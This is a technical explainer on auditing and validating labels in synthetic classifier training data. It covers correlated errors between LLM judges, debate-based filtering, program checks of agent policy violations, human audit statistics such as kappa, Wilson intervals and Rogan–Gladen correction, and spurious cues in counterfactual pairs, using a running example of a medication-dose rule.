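Models share mistakes on other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers on two public leaderboards and on a set of résumés. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. A shared origin explains some of this. Two Llama models built on the same language model agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models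 also had more similar errors, so replacing a weak second judge with a strong one may reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events, and the correlation between the errors of any two models was between 0.74 and 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. That is also true of human forecasters, but the paper puts their usual correlation at 0.1 to 0.3. These figures can't be carried over to rule checks, because judging whether a sentence states a dose is very different from predicting an event, but they are a reason to measure the overlap in errors before relying on a second opinion.

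The effect on a filter is easy to calculate. Let *m* be the share of wrong labels that each of two judges misses, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss labels independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

Suppose 200 labels are wrong and each judge misses 30% of them. One judge leaves 60 wrong labels, and adding a second, independent judge cuts that to 18. If the judges' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the two together leave 39. At 0.8 they leave 52, so the second judge catches only 8 that the first missed.

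For the same reason, the most accurate available model isn't always the best second judge. Suppose the first judge misses 60 of the 200 wrong labels. A strong model might miss only 30, but if the first judge also missed all of those, 30 wrong labels get past both. A weaker model might miss 60, but if the first judge missed only 15 of those, only 15 get past both.

### A debate over each label

Mazza and Levi built *BARRED* around a panel. The process starts from a description of the rule and a few unlabelled texts, and runs as follows:

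1. A model lists the ways in which cases under the rule can vary, such as how a message repeats an earlier one, and writes several specific versions of each.
2. A program picks one of these versions and a label at random.
3. The generator writes a case with that label, close to the boundary of the rule, and explains why the label is right.
4. An advocate argues for the label, using the generator's explanation. It never changes its position.
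5. Two judges read the case and the advocate's argument, and each gives its own label. If they differ, or agree on a different label, they see the other arguments and vote again.
6. If both judges give the intended label in the same round, the case enters the training data. Otherwise the generator receives the objections and revises the case, keeping the same label and the same kind of difficulty. After a fixed number of failures, the program discards the case.

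With *k* judges, and *χ* equal to 1 when judge *i* gives the intended label *y* after round *t*, a case *x* with explanation *r* is valid if this holds in some round:

$$\text{Valid}(x, y, r) = \mathbb{1}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{k} \chi_i^{(t)} = k\Bigr]$$

One of the four test rules requires a customer-service agent to send a set message once a user has repeated or rephrased the same message three times. In one run, the intended label was that the user had not repeated a message often enough to trigger the rule, and the assigned difficulty was that questions with opposite meanings should not count as repeats. The generator wrote a dialogue about parlays, bets that pay out only if every part (or "leg") wins. The user asks whether adding legs increases the payout, then whether adding legs decreases it, then whether removing legs decreases it.

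The two judges disagreed, and in the second round both reversed their verdicts, so they still disagreed. The objection was that all three questions could reasonably count as rephrasings of one message about legs and payouts. The generator then deleted the question about decreasing and added one about cashing out a bet early.

The revised label is safer because at most two of the user's messages now resemble each other, but the case is also much easier. The original dialogue tested whether opposite questions count as repeats, which hardly matters in the revised one. The objection had exposed a gap in the rule, and the revision left it open, although the person who wrote the rule could have closed it by deciding whether opposite questions count.

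Mazza and Levi measured the value of the debate by training classifiers on data made in three ways. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on texts that people labelled and on synthetic texts whose labels a person had checked.

| How the training data was checked | Human test set | Synthetic test set |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and revision | 85% | 99% |
| No check | 58% | 65% |
| One model criticising and revising its own output | 53% | 65% |

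Without a check, many labels were evidently wrong. Self-criticism didn't help and may have done harm, which Mazza and Levi attribute to a single model's tendency to reinforce its first judgement. But their comparison doesn't show that the arguing matters. They didn't test two judges labelling each case without an advocate, or a debate used only to filter cases, with no revision by the generator. Two blind judges with revision might have done just as well with less computation.

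The advocate may make the check worse. The judges see the intended label together with an argument for it, and this combination made judges in the study by Cai and colleagues more willing to accept wrong answers. *BARRED* gives an example in which the text explains what a vaccine adjuvant does and the intended label is "no health advice". One judge disagreed at first, then agreed because both other agents found the text purely informational. One of those agents was the advocate, which would have argued for the intended label in any case. The final label looks right here, but judges face the same pressure when the intended label is wrong.

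The generator, the advocate and the judges were also all copies of one model, GPT-5-mini. The copies can disagree, and over 30% of 1,350 recorded debates on research plans involved a split, a changed answer or a verdict against the intended label. But they can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. GPT-5-mini alone gave the right label for only 73% of human-labelled health texts, so agreement between two copies is weak evidence on that task. A team that uses the method should choose judges from different developers and compare the results with and without the advocate.

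### Checks by program

If a rule is precise enough, a program can check it without a model. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that use tools, for instance to send a payment or edit a database. Its rules come from templates such as "each transfer must not exceed $500", and each template includes code that checks the rule. For this rule, the code compares the amount in the agent's command with 500.

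Their procedure labels the command an agent actually gives and does not use the intended label. A model writes a request meant to lead to a violation or to a permitted action. An agent that hasn't seen the policy responds with a command, and the system runs it in a test environment and records what happens. Two labellers then assess the command. One is the program, which returns "compliant", "violating" or "unknown". The other is a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, which reads the policy and the record. The table compares the two sets of labels on all 3,311 records released for training and development.

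| | Model: compliant | Model: violating |
|---|---|---|
| **Program: compliant** | 1,930 | 11 |
| **Program: violating** | 180 | 915 |
| **Program: unknown** | 146 | 129 |

The model and the program agreed on 93.7% of the records for which the program gave a definite answer. In nearly all the disagreements, the model labelled a record compliant and the program labelled it violating. The model disagreed with 16% of the program's violation labels, but only 0.6% of its compliant labels. If the program is right, the model missed about one violation in six, which is not apparent from the overall agreement rate. The program could also be wrong, for example because it reads the wrong field. Shang and colleagues have not settled all the disagreements, and reading a few dozen of the 180 records would do much to show which is right.

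They also trained a guard model on each set of labels for ten rounds. The table gives the share of attempted violations that got past the guard and the share of harmless sessions in which the guard blocked something. The first figure in each cell is for scenarios similar to the training scenarios, and the second is for less similar ones.

| Labels used in training | Violations that got through | Harmless sessions blocked |
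|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Language model | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |
| Program | 11.4% / 11.2% | 6.5% / 2.6% |

Both sets of labels helped, and the guard trained on the model's labels was stricter, even though the model was the more lenient labeller. Each run generated its own training examples, so the difference may come from the examples rather than the labels. The experiment shows that program labels are good enough to train on, but not which labels are better.

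A program for the dose rule could search each sentence for a name on the national list of prescription medicines and for a number followed by a unit. With the British list, it would always label the melatonin sentence correctly, regardless of how the models label it. It would also flag "A box of amoxicillin contains 20 tablets" unless someone had coded the exception for packages. For "Take two of the pink ones at breakfast", it should return "unknown" because the sentence contains no name to look up.

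If the program could label everything, nobody would need to train a classifier. Shang and colleagues train one because many operators write their policies in ordinary language, without matching code, and because a check may need information that isn't available until the command has run. For the dose rule, the classifier is needed for the sentences the program can't decide. A team that keeps only texts with a definite program label would therefore train the classifier to imitate a word search. It makes more sense to let the program overrule a judge on plain cases and to send the cases it can't decide to judges or people.

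### Inserting violations under control

A team can set up the generation so that an agent following its instructions correctly must break the rule, instead of checking afterwards whether the text breaks it. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLIBENCH*, built 318 customer-service dialogues this way, with an average of 3.7 violations each. They had a model rewrite real companies' guidelines to conflict with the originals. A simulated agent then followed a document in which altered versions replaced 30% of the guidelines for the task at hand. Another model tracked which guideline applied at each turn, and the turn was labelled "violating" if that guideline was an altered one.

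The alterations had to meet two conditions that would be useful for any rewriting prompt. The change had to be visible in the text, such as a different question or a missing statement, and it had to make the original guideline impossible to satisfy. If the guideline is to offer at most three options, the alteration "offer only two" fails the second condition, because an agent that offers two still complies with the original. Early versions of the prompt often produced alterations that failed one condition or the other.

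Several judges built on different models then voted on whether each reply followed the guideline the agent had received, and the system regenerated replies that failed. This is easier to judge than whether a reply breaks a rule. For example, a judge can confirm that a reply says "take 500 mg" without deciding what counts as a specific dose. It is harder to judge whether the altered guideline really conflicts with the original, but this has to be done only once per alteration rather than once per text, so a person could check every alteration.

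Yang and colleagues also wanted violations that are hard to detect, so they reversed the usual filter. One judge confirmed that the altered reply differed in substance from the original. Another was given the altered reply and the original guideline, and they kept the alteration only if this judge failed to detect a violation. This selects difficult cases, but it also selects wrong labels, since a judge will usually find no violation where there is none. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alterations don't really break the guideline, and the judge detects 80% of real violations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The filter keeps 190 real violations and about 48 false ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 20%. The conditions on the alterations and the first judge should keep false violations rare, but a team that uses this step should have people read the examples it keeps.

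GPT-5, a model from August 2025, detected between 78% and 84% of the violations in the finished dialogues, depending on the industry. Yang and colleagues read its errors and found that it was too strict with compliant turns, for instance by demanding exact wording that no guideline required, and too lenient with violations. The most common cause was matching the turn to the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57% of the errors on compliant turns and 70% of the errors on violations. A judge that checks a rewrite for one known rule can't make that mistake, which is another reason to use a separate call for each rule.

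### What filtering throws away

A panel of judges can reject difficult texts that are correctly labelled, as the generator's own check can, and each added judge removes more of them.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 rewrites, of which 700 are easy and correctly labelled, 200 are hard and correctly labelled, and 100 are mislabelled. A judge agrees with the intended label on 98% of the easy ones, 60% of the hard ones and 20% of the mislabelled ones. The table shows what remains after filtering with one, two or three such judges, if a rewrite is kept only when every judge agrees with its label and the judges' errors are independent.

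| Judges that must agree | Easy, right | Hard, right | Wrong | Share of labels that are wrong | Hard texts among the right ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 200 | 100 | 10.0% | 22% |
| One | 686 | 120 | 20 | 2.4% | 15% |
| Two | 672 | 72 | 4 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Three | 659 | 43 | 1 | 0.1% | 6% |

The first judge is worth adding because it removes 80 wrong labels, though it also removes 80 hard examples. The third removes only 3 wrong labels, along with 29 hard examples. A team that looks only at the share of wrong labels would keep adding judges and end up with accurately labelled data made up mostly of easy examples such as "The usual dose of amoxicillin is 500 mg".

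The records from *AgentPolicyForge* suggest that a program can skew the data in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled as violations 47% of the records that the program marked "unknown" and 31% of those it could decide. Shang and colleagues used only the decided records in both training experiments, so they probably lost violations at a higher rate than compliant cases. Revision has a comparable effect when it replaces a contested case with an easier one, as it did with the parlay dialogue, but the effect is harder to notice because the number of examples stays the same.

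Using different thresholds for different examples can limit the loss. For its image data, *Shieldstral* has a model score every pair of image and question, and filters the rare violations less strictly than the plentiful compliant examples. This keeps more of the violations, but more of them have wrong labels. Sending contested texts to people instead of deleting them can also limit the loss. In the example with one judge, people would have to read 174 of the 1,000 texts.

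### Measuring the loss

A team can find out what its filter removes in four ways, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Compare rejection rates by type.** If the prompt asked for doses in milligrams, in spoonfuls and in words, count how many of each the filter rejected. A filter that rejects 4% of the milligram texts and 45% of those in words is either catching a weakness of the generator or deleting a whole kind of violation.
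2. **Read a random sample of the rejected texts.** People label them without seeing the intended label or the judge's verdict. In the example with one judge, 94 of the 174 rejected texts, or 54%, had the right label.
3. **Compare difficulty before and after.** Score all texts with a small classifier trained on other data and count how many fall near the threshold, say between 0.3 and 0.7. If that share drops sharply after filtering, the filter is removing borderline cases.
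4. **Train on both versions.** Train one classifier on the filtered texts and another on an equally large random draw from the unfiltered ones, so that a difference in quantity can't explain the result. A third can use the filtered texts with some easy ones replaced by rejected texts that people found to be correctly labelled. If the third does best on borderline texts, the filter was too strict.

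The fourth comparison works only with a test set that did not pass through the same filter. Otherwise the test set also lacks borderline texts, and the classifier trained on cleaner, easier data will look better than it is. This problem is hard to avoid entirely, even in careful work. Shang and colleagues began with 1,620 candidate test sessions in scenarios similar to the training data. The program's strict checks removed 437, and human review and balancing removed another 113. A reviewer later labelled 100 of the final test sessions, drawn from both sets of scenarios, without seeing the existing labels, and 98 of the labels matched. This is strong evidence that the labels on the remaining sessions are right, but the reviewer saw none of the sessions that the program could not decide.

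## How people audit a sample of the labels

A judge or a program can estimate how many labels are wrong, but people have to read some of the texts to check that estimate. In a human audit, people label a sample of the synthetic examples, and the share of intended labels they reject estimates the error rate for the whole set. Reading 200 short texts takes only a few hours, but keeping the auditors from learning which answer the team expects is harder.

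### Reading each text blind

An audit that includes the dose rule could run like this:

1. A program groups the examples by rule and intended label, and draws a random sample from each group.
2. The program removes the intended label, the partner text, the generator's justification and any judge's verdict. It then shuffles the texts and puts the two halves of each pair in different sessions.
3. After some practice on texts outside the sample, at least two people label each text without consulting each other. They have the full rule, with its definitions and exceptions, and choose "violating", "compliant" or "the rule does not settle this". They also mark the words that decided their answer.
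4. The team saves these first answers and compares them with the intended labels. If both auditors give the opposite label, the intended label counts as wrong.
5. If the auditors disagree with each other, a third person decides. If the rule doesn't settle a text, whoever wrote the rule decides and amends the wording.

Shuffling matters because auditors who know that a batch contains only intended violations may start to see violations that aren't there. Sen and colleagues took a similar precaution by labelling their 600 machine edits without seeing the source texts.

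If auditors can't answer "the rule does not settle this", they have to guess when it doesn't, and their guesses look like firm judgements. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an ambiguous item or criterion can have several correct ratings, and finds that ignoring this can badly distort comparisons between language-model judges and people.

*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) resolved disagreements more carefully than most. Its data are requests to a chatbot, often with images, and proposed answers. Two people from a pool of five labelled each case, and a model then assessed it separately, which could expose mistakes that both people had made. If any of the three disagreed, a lead adjudicator and another model each proposed a label. Three people who had not worked on the case then voted on the proposals without knowing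 where each came from.

After the blind labelling, the auditors need a second pass in which they see both halves of each pair and check whether anything changed besides what the rule is about. For example, in the first pass they would find nothing wrong with "Take 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day and don't bother your doctor", because the label is right, but next to the source text the extra advice is obvious. The second pass has to come last because seeing both texts gives away the intended labels. He et al. checked their pairs in the same order, but their second check covered only whether the two judgements were related as intended.

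### What agreement between auditors shows

Suppose two auditors label 100 texts about the dose rule, half of them intended violations, and settle on a definite answer for each:

| | Auditor B: violating | Auditor B: compliant |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A: violating** | 45 | 5 |
| **Auditor A: compliant** | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 85 texts, but two people answering at random would also agree on many. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then

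$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Auditor A answers "violating" 50% of the time and auditor B 55%. By chance, both would say "violating" on 0.50 × 0.55 of the texts and "compliant" on 0.50 × 0.45, for a total chance agreement of 0.50. Their observed agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all texts have the same label. Suppose two auditors label 100 intended violations. They agree that 90 are violating and 2 are compliant, and disagree on the other 8, with each auditor calling four of those violating. They agree on 92% of the texts, but chance agreement is 88.7%, so kappa is only 0.29. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on synthetic verdicts that are mostly "compliant", so it uses Gwet's AC1 instead. For two labels, chance agreement in AC1 is 2*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the average share of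 "violating" answers. For the same 100 texts, AC1 is 0.91.

A team therefore shouldn't compare an AC1 from one audit with a kappa from another. *AdaGuard* describes its average AC1 of 0.86 as similar to a kappa of 0.85 reported elsewhere. Its AC1 comes from one person and a model scoring 82 reasoning traces. With contrastive pairs, a team can easily avoid this problem by computing kappa on violating and compliant texts together, since the sample can contain equal numbers of both.

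Low agreement can result from an unclear rule rather than a bad generator. For example, two auditors might disagree about "Amoxicillin comes in 500 mg capsules." Auditor A labels it violating because the rule defines a specific dose as an amount with a unit, and "500 mg" is one. Auditor B labels it compliant because it gives the strength of a capsule and doesn't tell anyone how much to take. The rule's exception for the contents of a package doesn't clearly apply. Both auditors have read the rule carefully, and more training wouldn't make them agree.

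Suppose 12 of the 15 disagreements in the table are about capsule strengths. The rule's author adds the sentence "The strength of a capsule or tablet is not a dose unless the text says how many to take". If both auditors now label those 12 texts compliant, agreement rises to 97% and kappa to 0.94, although the texts haven't changed. The intended labels still need checking against the revised rule, because the generator may have written "Amoxicillin comes in 500 mg capsules" as an example of a violation.

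Before changing anything, the team should look at the texts where at least one auditor rejected the intended label. When both auditors reject it and mark the same words, the generator has probably made a mistake. When the auditors disagree with each other, particularly on many texts of one type, the team should check the rule first.

### How many texts to read

If auditors find 6 wrong labels in a random sample of 200, the best estimate for the whole set is 3%, but another sample might have contained 3 or 10. The Wilson interval gives a range of error rates that fit the result. With *n* texts, a share *p̂* of wrong labels among them, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

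$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Wrong labels found | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 3% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 6 in 200 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 24 in 800 | 3% | 2.0% to 4.4% |

Checking four times as many texts roughly halves the width of the confidence interval, so enlarging the sample soon stops being worth the effort. The size of the full dataset hardly matters, so a random sample of 200 is about as informative for 4 million examples as for 10,000.

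A sample can contain no errors even when some of the labels are wrong. If 3% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no wrong label about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048. A sample of 100 with no errors therefore rules out error rates much above 3%, while a sample of 20 with no errors rules out only rates above about 14%.

These ranges account for chance in which texts were sampled, but not for the auditors' mistakes. If 1% of labels are wrong and the auditors mistakenly reject 3% of the right ones, they will report an error rate of almost 4%, however many texts they read. When errors are rare, it is worth having a third person recheck every rejected label.

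A rule with few examples needs its own sample. Suppose 200 of 10,000 examples concern the rule against discouraging people from seeing a doctor, and half of those 200 have the wrong label. A random sample of 200 from the whole set would contain about four of them. There is a 1 in 16 chance that all four labels would be right, and even two wrong labels would add only one percentage point to the overall error rate. A separate sample of 100 examples for this rule would reveal the problem, because about 50 of them would have the wrong label.

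The team then has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the data. Suppose the rare rule makes up 2% of the data, and auditors find 50 wrong labels in 100 texts for that rule and 2 in 100 for all the other rules. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 2%, or about 3%, whereas pooling the two samples would give 52 in 200, or 26%. The violation and compliant labels need the same weighting, because a generator that often fails to write violations may rarely fail to write compliant texts.

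### Correcting a judge's estimate

A judge can read all 10,000 examples, but its error estimate may be far off. People can read only a few hundred, but they also reveal how often the judge is wrong. Suppose they audit a random 400 that the judge has also labelled:

| | Judge rejects the intended label | Judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **People: label wrong** | 18 | 6 |
| **People: label right** | 19 | 357 |

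On the other 9,600 texts, the judge rejects 10% of the labels. The share of labels that are wrong is lower, mainly because the judge also rejects some correct ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical tests. Let *p* be the share of labels that the judge rejects, and let *c* and *r* again be the shares of wrong and right labels it rejects. The true error rate *e* is then

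$$e = \frac{p - r}{c - r}$$

Here *c* is 18 out of 24, or 75%, and *r* is 19 out of 376, or about 5%, so the corrected estimate is 7.1%.

Prediction-powered inference takes a simpler route. In the audited sample the judge rejected 37 of 400 labels (9.25%) and people rejected 24 (6%), so the judge's figure was 3.25 points too high. Subtracting this from 10% gives 6.75%. In general, with *p*<sub>s</sub> and *h*<sub>s</sub> as the shares that the judge and people reject in the sample,

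$$e = p - (p_s - h_s)$$

A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get. For yes/no labels, it gives nearly the same result as estimating the error rate separately for the texts the judge rejected and those it accepted. People found wrong labels in 18 of the 37 rejected texts they checked and 6 of the 363 accepted ones. Applied to all 10,000 texts, these rates imply about 485 wrong labels among the 997 the judge rejected and 149 among the rest, or 6.3% overall.

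The table compares the estimates. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to sampling, in percentage points.

| Method | Estimated share of wrong labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10.0% | 0.3 |
| People alone, 400 texts | 6.0% | 1.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.1% | 1.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.8% | 1.3 |
| PPI++ | 6.3% | 1.0 |

The judge's own estimate varies least but is the least accurate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less certain than one that ignores the judge, because the correction rests on only 24 wrong labels and divides by a number below 1. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues found that a corrected judge helps most when the true share is near 50%. None of the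 seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, would have given a better estimate than human labels alone. When only a few per cent of labels are wrong, a team gains little from the judge's figures and can report the human audit alone.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the audited texts contain a different share of wrong labels from the rest. For example, a team might collect 100 wrong and 100 right labels to measure *c* and *r* well. Prediction-powered inference would then give a biased answer, but Rogan–Gladen would not, as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the audited texts as on the rest. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the balance of the human-labelled sample. Rogan–Gladen's bias stayed below 0.007 on average, while the bias of the paper's own method reached 0.14.

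The rates *c* and *r* may change if the generator changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. The equivalent of *c* − *r*, or Youden's J, which measures how well a judge separates right from wrong, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In Fiedler's case study, using one model's correction for both confidently ranked the more accurate model lower. A team that switches generators should therefore measure *c* and *r* again.

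Correcting a judge's rate with a very small human sample can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, only three items in the human sample were missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Across all catalogues, the judge made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled out, so its overall rate was only 4 points off. A team therefore can't use even an accurate overall rate to work out which labels to remove.

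### What published audits found

Published audits report similar percentages for different things. Song and colleagues, who pair one image with several policies, ran two checks. In the blind check, people saw the image and the policies but not the label, and their answers matched the benchmark's 88% of the time on one part of the test set and 90% on the other. In the second check, people also saw the label, and they judged it reasonable for 95% of the items in each part.

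Song and colleagues think the gap arises because people often overlook small clauses that change the answer, which is plausible because each image came with seven policies. But people who see a label may also accept it too readily, and judging a label "reasonable" is a lower bar than choosing the same answer oneself. The blind figure mixes wrong labels with human mistakes, so it doesn't show that 10% to 12% of labels are wrong, and the true share could also be higher than the 5% implied by the other figure. Another reader could settle most of this by reviewing only the disputed items, seeing both answers without being told which is the benchmark's.

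*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes PolicyGuardBench, a dataset of about 60,000 pairs, each containing a rule and a record of what an AI agent did on a website. People set the labelling guidelines, a language model wrote most of the labels, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. When people labelled 287 of the pairs again, they agreed with 89.8% of the existing labels. For a random sample of that size, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate is about 7% to 14%. Wen and colleagues report that most of the disagreements came from ambiguous rules or cases that required specialist knowledge. Some of those pairs may have no correct label until someone rewrites the rule, so the share of labels that are simply wrong is probably below 10%.

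In *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), three people checked 743 synthetic dialogues, of which 399 were labelled compliant and 344 violating. They compared every reply with every rule, and the kappa between their labels and the dataset's was 0.85. With labels this evenly balanced, that corresponds to agreement on roughly 93% of the dialogues. The sample was deliberately difficult, with a median of ten rules per dialogue instead of four and six turns instead of two, so it probably makes the dataset look worse than it is and can't provide an error rate for the whole. Hoover and colleagues had already removed ambiguous rules by hand, which should have raised agreement.

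Shang and colleagues found 98% agreement for their test sessions, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.96. The reviewer could answer "undecidable" but never did, presumably because earlier checks had already discarded the doubtful cases. In both disagreements, the session was labelled violating and the reviewer considered it compliant. Since only one person read the sample, the result doesn't show how often two people would agree. Shang and colleagues also say that the agreement doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels, and they have not measured the accuracy of their training labels.

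He and colleagues report agreement between annotators before anyone resolved the disagreements. Two annotators chose the same one of four actions (allow, warn, review or refuse) in 85.5% of 27,819 cases (kappa 0.76). They agreed on 89.9% of 7,732 checks of how two related cases should differ (kappa 0.80). These figures reflect the difficulty of the task, and the final labels, which went through a vote, may be considerably better. The readers in *Truth or Twist?* reached a kappa of only 0.55, which leaves more doubt about the correct labels.

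### Who the auditors are and what they see

Auditors need to know the facts that the rule depends on. Two American auditors might both mislabel the British melatonin sentence as compliant, and kappa would count that as agreement. A pharmacist could check the texts that mention unfamiliar drugs.

Experts can also mislabel a text by judging whether it is correct instead of whether it breaks the rule. A pharmacist who knows that 500 mg is a normal dose of amoxicillin may see nothing wrong with stating it, but the rule forbids it even when it is correct. Song and colleagues told their auditors to apply the written policy and ignore their personal preferences and general ideas of safety. For the data set described in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), 20 to 30 long-term annotators trained on the categories, labelled trial examples and passed an exam before they started. None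 of these audits seems to have compared experts with other readers on the same texts, so it is unclear how much expertise improves the labels.

Auditing the dose rule is harmless, but reading synthetic threats or encouragement to self-harm can be distressing. Teams can keep these samples small, because reading 800 texts instead of 200 gives only a moderately better estimate. They can also split the work into short sessions and let people skip texts. Song and colleagues warned their auditors about disturbing images and let them skip any. But skipping makes the sample less random, since people probably skip the most extreme examples. If auditors skip 10 of 200 texts and find 6 wrong labels among the rest, the share of wrong labels in the full sample could be anywhere from 3% (6 in 200) to 8% (16 in 200), and the team should report both figures.

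Auditors should not see the generator's justification until they have answered. Plausible explanations made judge models more likely to accept wrong answers, and they may affect people the same way, though there is little direct evidence from audits. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* lists as a weakness that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which could have biased people towards it, but it didn't measure the effect.

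A team could measure how justifications affect auditors' judgments with little extra work. After the blind round, it shows the auditors the justifications for the labels they rejected and for an equal number they accepted, and records every change of mind. A change corrects a real mistake if the justification points out a specific dose the auditor overlooked, such as "two tablets". But if auditors start to accept "a moderate amount several times a day" as a specific dose, the justification has misled them, and the team should keep their first answers.

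## False cues that rewriting removes and adds

A classifier can learn the wrong thing from the dose data even if an audit finds every label correct. Suppose the generator wrote every violation with an amount in figures, such as "500 mg", and no compliant text contains a figure. A classifier could then get every example right by flagging any text with a digit. In use, it would wrongly flag "A box of amoxicillin contains 20 tablets" and miss "Take two of the pink ones at breakfast".

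Auditors are unlikely to notice such cues, because they read one text at a time and each text fits its label. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that such artefacts are visible only across a whole dataset.

A real example is the 112 research plans that Mazza and Levi found without a closing tag. The instructions required the tag, so the label "violating" was right for all 112. After restoring the tags, they kept 30 plans as examples for generating training data and used the other 82 as compliant test cases, with the annotator's faulty copies of those 82 as the violating ones. A classifier now has to recognise many different faults, and the test set contains each plan both with and without a fault.

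The dose data need a similar repair, with figures under both labels:

| | With digits | Without digits |
|---|---|---|
| **Violating** | The usual dose of amoxicillin is 500 mg three times a day. | The usual dose of amoxicillin is five hundred milligrams three times a day. |
| **Compliant** | A box of amoxicillin contains 20 tablets. | The usual dose of amoxicillin is on the label your pharmacist gave you. |

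If the four kinds of text are equally common, the digit detector is right on half of them, no better than chance. But if only one text in twenty is a counterexample (a violation in words or a compliant text with figures), the detector is still right 95% of the time, and training will do little to move the classifier away from it. The team should therefore request a fixed number of each kind.

### What a pair cancels

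A word that the edits don't change appears under both labels, like the genre words in Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews, so it can't predict the label on its own. The same is true of everything else the original and edited texts share, including topic, tone and spelling mistakes, even if nobody thought of it. Balancing the data by hand, by contrast, only deals with cues that somebody has listed.

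A feature that the edits keep adding or removing can predict the label. Let *a* be the number of pairs in which only the violating half has the feature, *b* the number in which only the compliant half has it, and *c* the number in which both do. Among the texts with the feature, the share that are violating is

$$P(\text{violating} \mid \text{feature}) = \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

The table gives invented counts for 1,000 pairs, before the repair.

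| Feature | Violating half only (*a*) | Compliant half only (*b*) | Both halves (*c*) | Share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amoxicillin" | 0 | 0 | 120 | 50% |
| any digit | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| "pharmacist" | 10 | 130 | 130 | 35% |
| "tablets" | 9 | 3 | 4 | 65% |

"Pharmacist" has become a sign of compliance because many edits replaced the whole phrase about the pharmacist's label with a dose.

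### Valid cues that nobody edited

Pairs cancel valid cues in the same way. The dose rule covers only prescription medicines, so the kind of medicine is a valid cue. But if the edits only add or remove amounts, both texts in each pair involve the same kind of medicine, and a classifier has no reason to use that cue.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, worked this out for a linear classifier. They divide the features of a text into valid cues that the edits change (*r*₁), valid cues that the edits leave alone (*r*₂) and spurious cues (*s*). In the original texts, all three are related to the label. Each edit moves *r*₁ to the values typical of the opposite label and leaves *r*₂ and *s* as they were. Over originals and edits together, *r*₂ and *s* are then equally unrelated to the label, and the best linear classifier gives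 both a weight of zero:

$$\hat w = \bigl(\Sigma_{r_1}^{-1}\mu_{r_1},\; 0,\; 0\bigr)$$

Here *μ* is the average of the edited cues for one label and *Σ* is their covariance. The pairs help by dropping *s* but hurt by dropping *r*₂, and Joshi and He prove that the harm can exceed the benefit. If the spurious cues are as strong as all the valid ones together, and every feature has the same variance, this happens whenever the edited cues make up less than about 77% of the total strength of the valid cues. Real classifiers aren't linear, so the figure is only illustrative.

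They took the edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorted them by type. They then trained the language model RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and tested it on edits of every type. The table shows some of the results as percent accuracy.

| Training data (1,400 examples) | Words replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
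|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples, no pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Pairs with words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Pairs with words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

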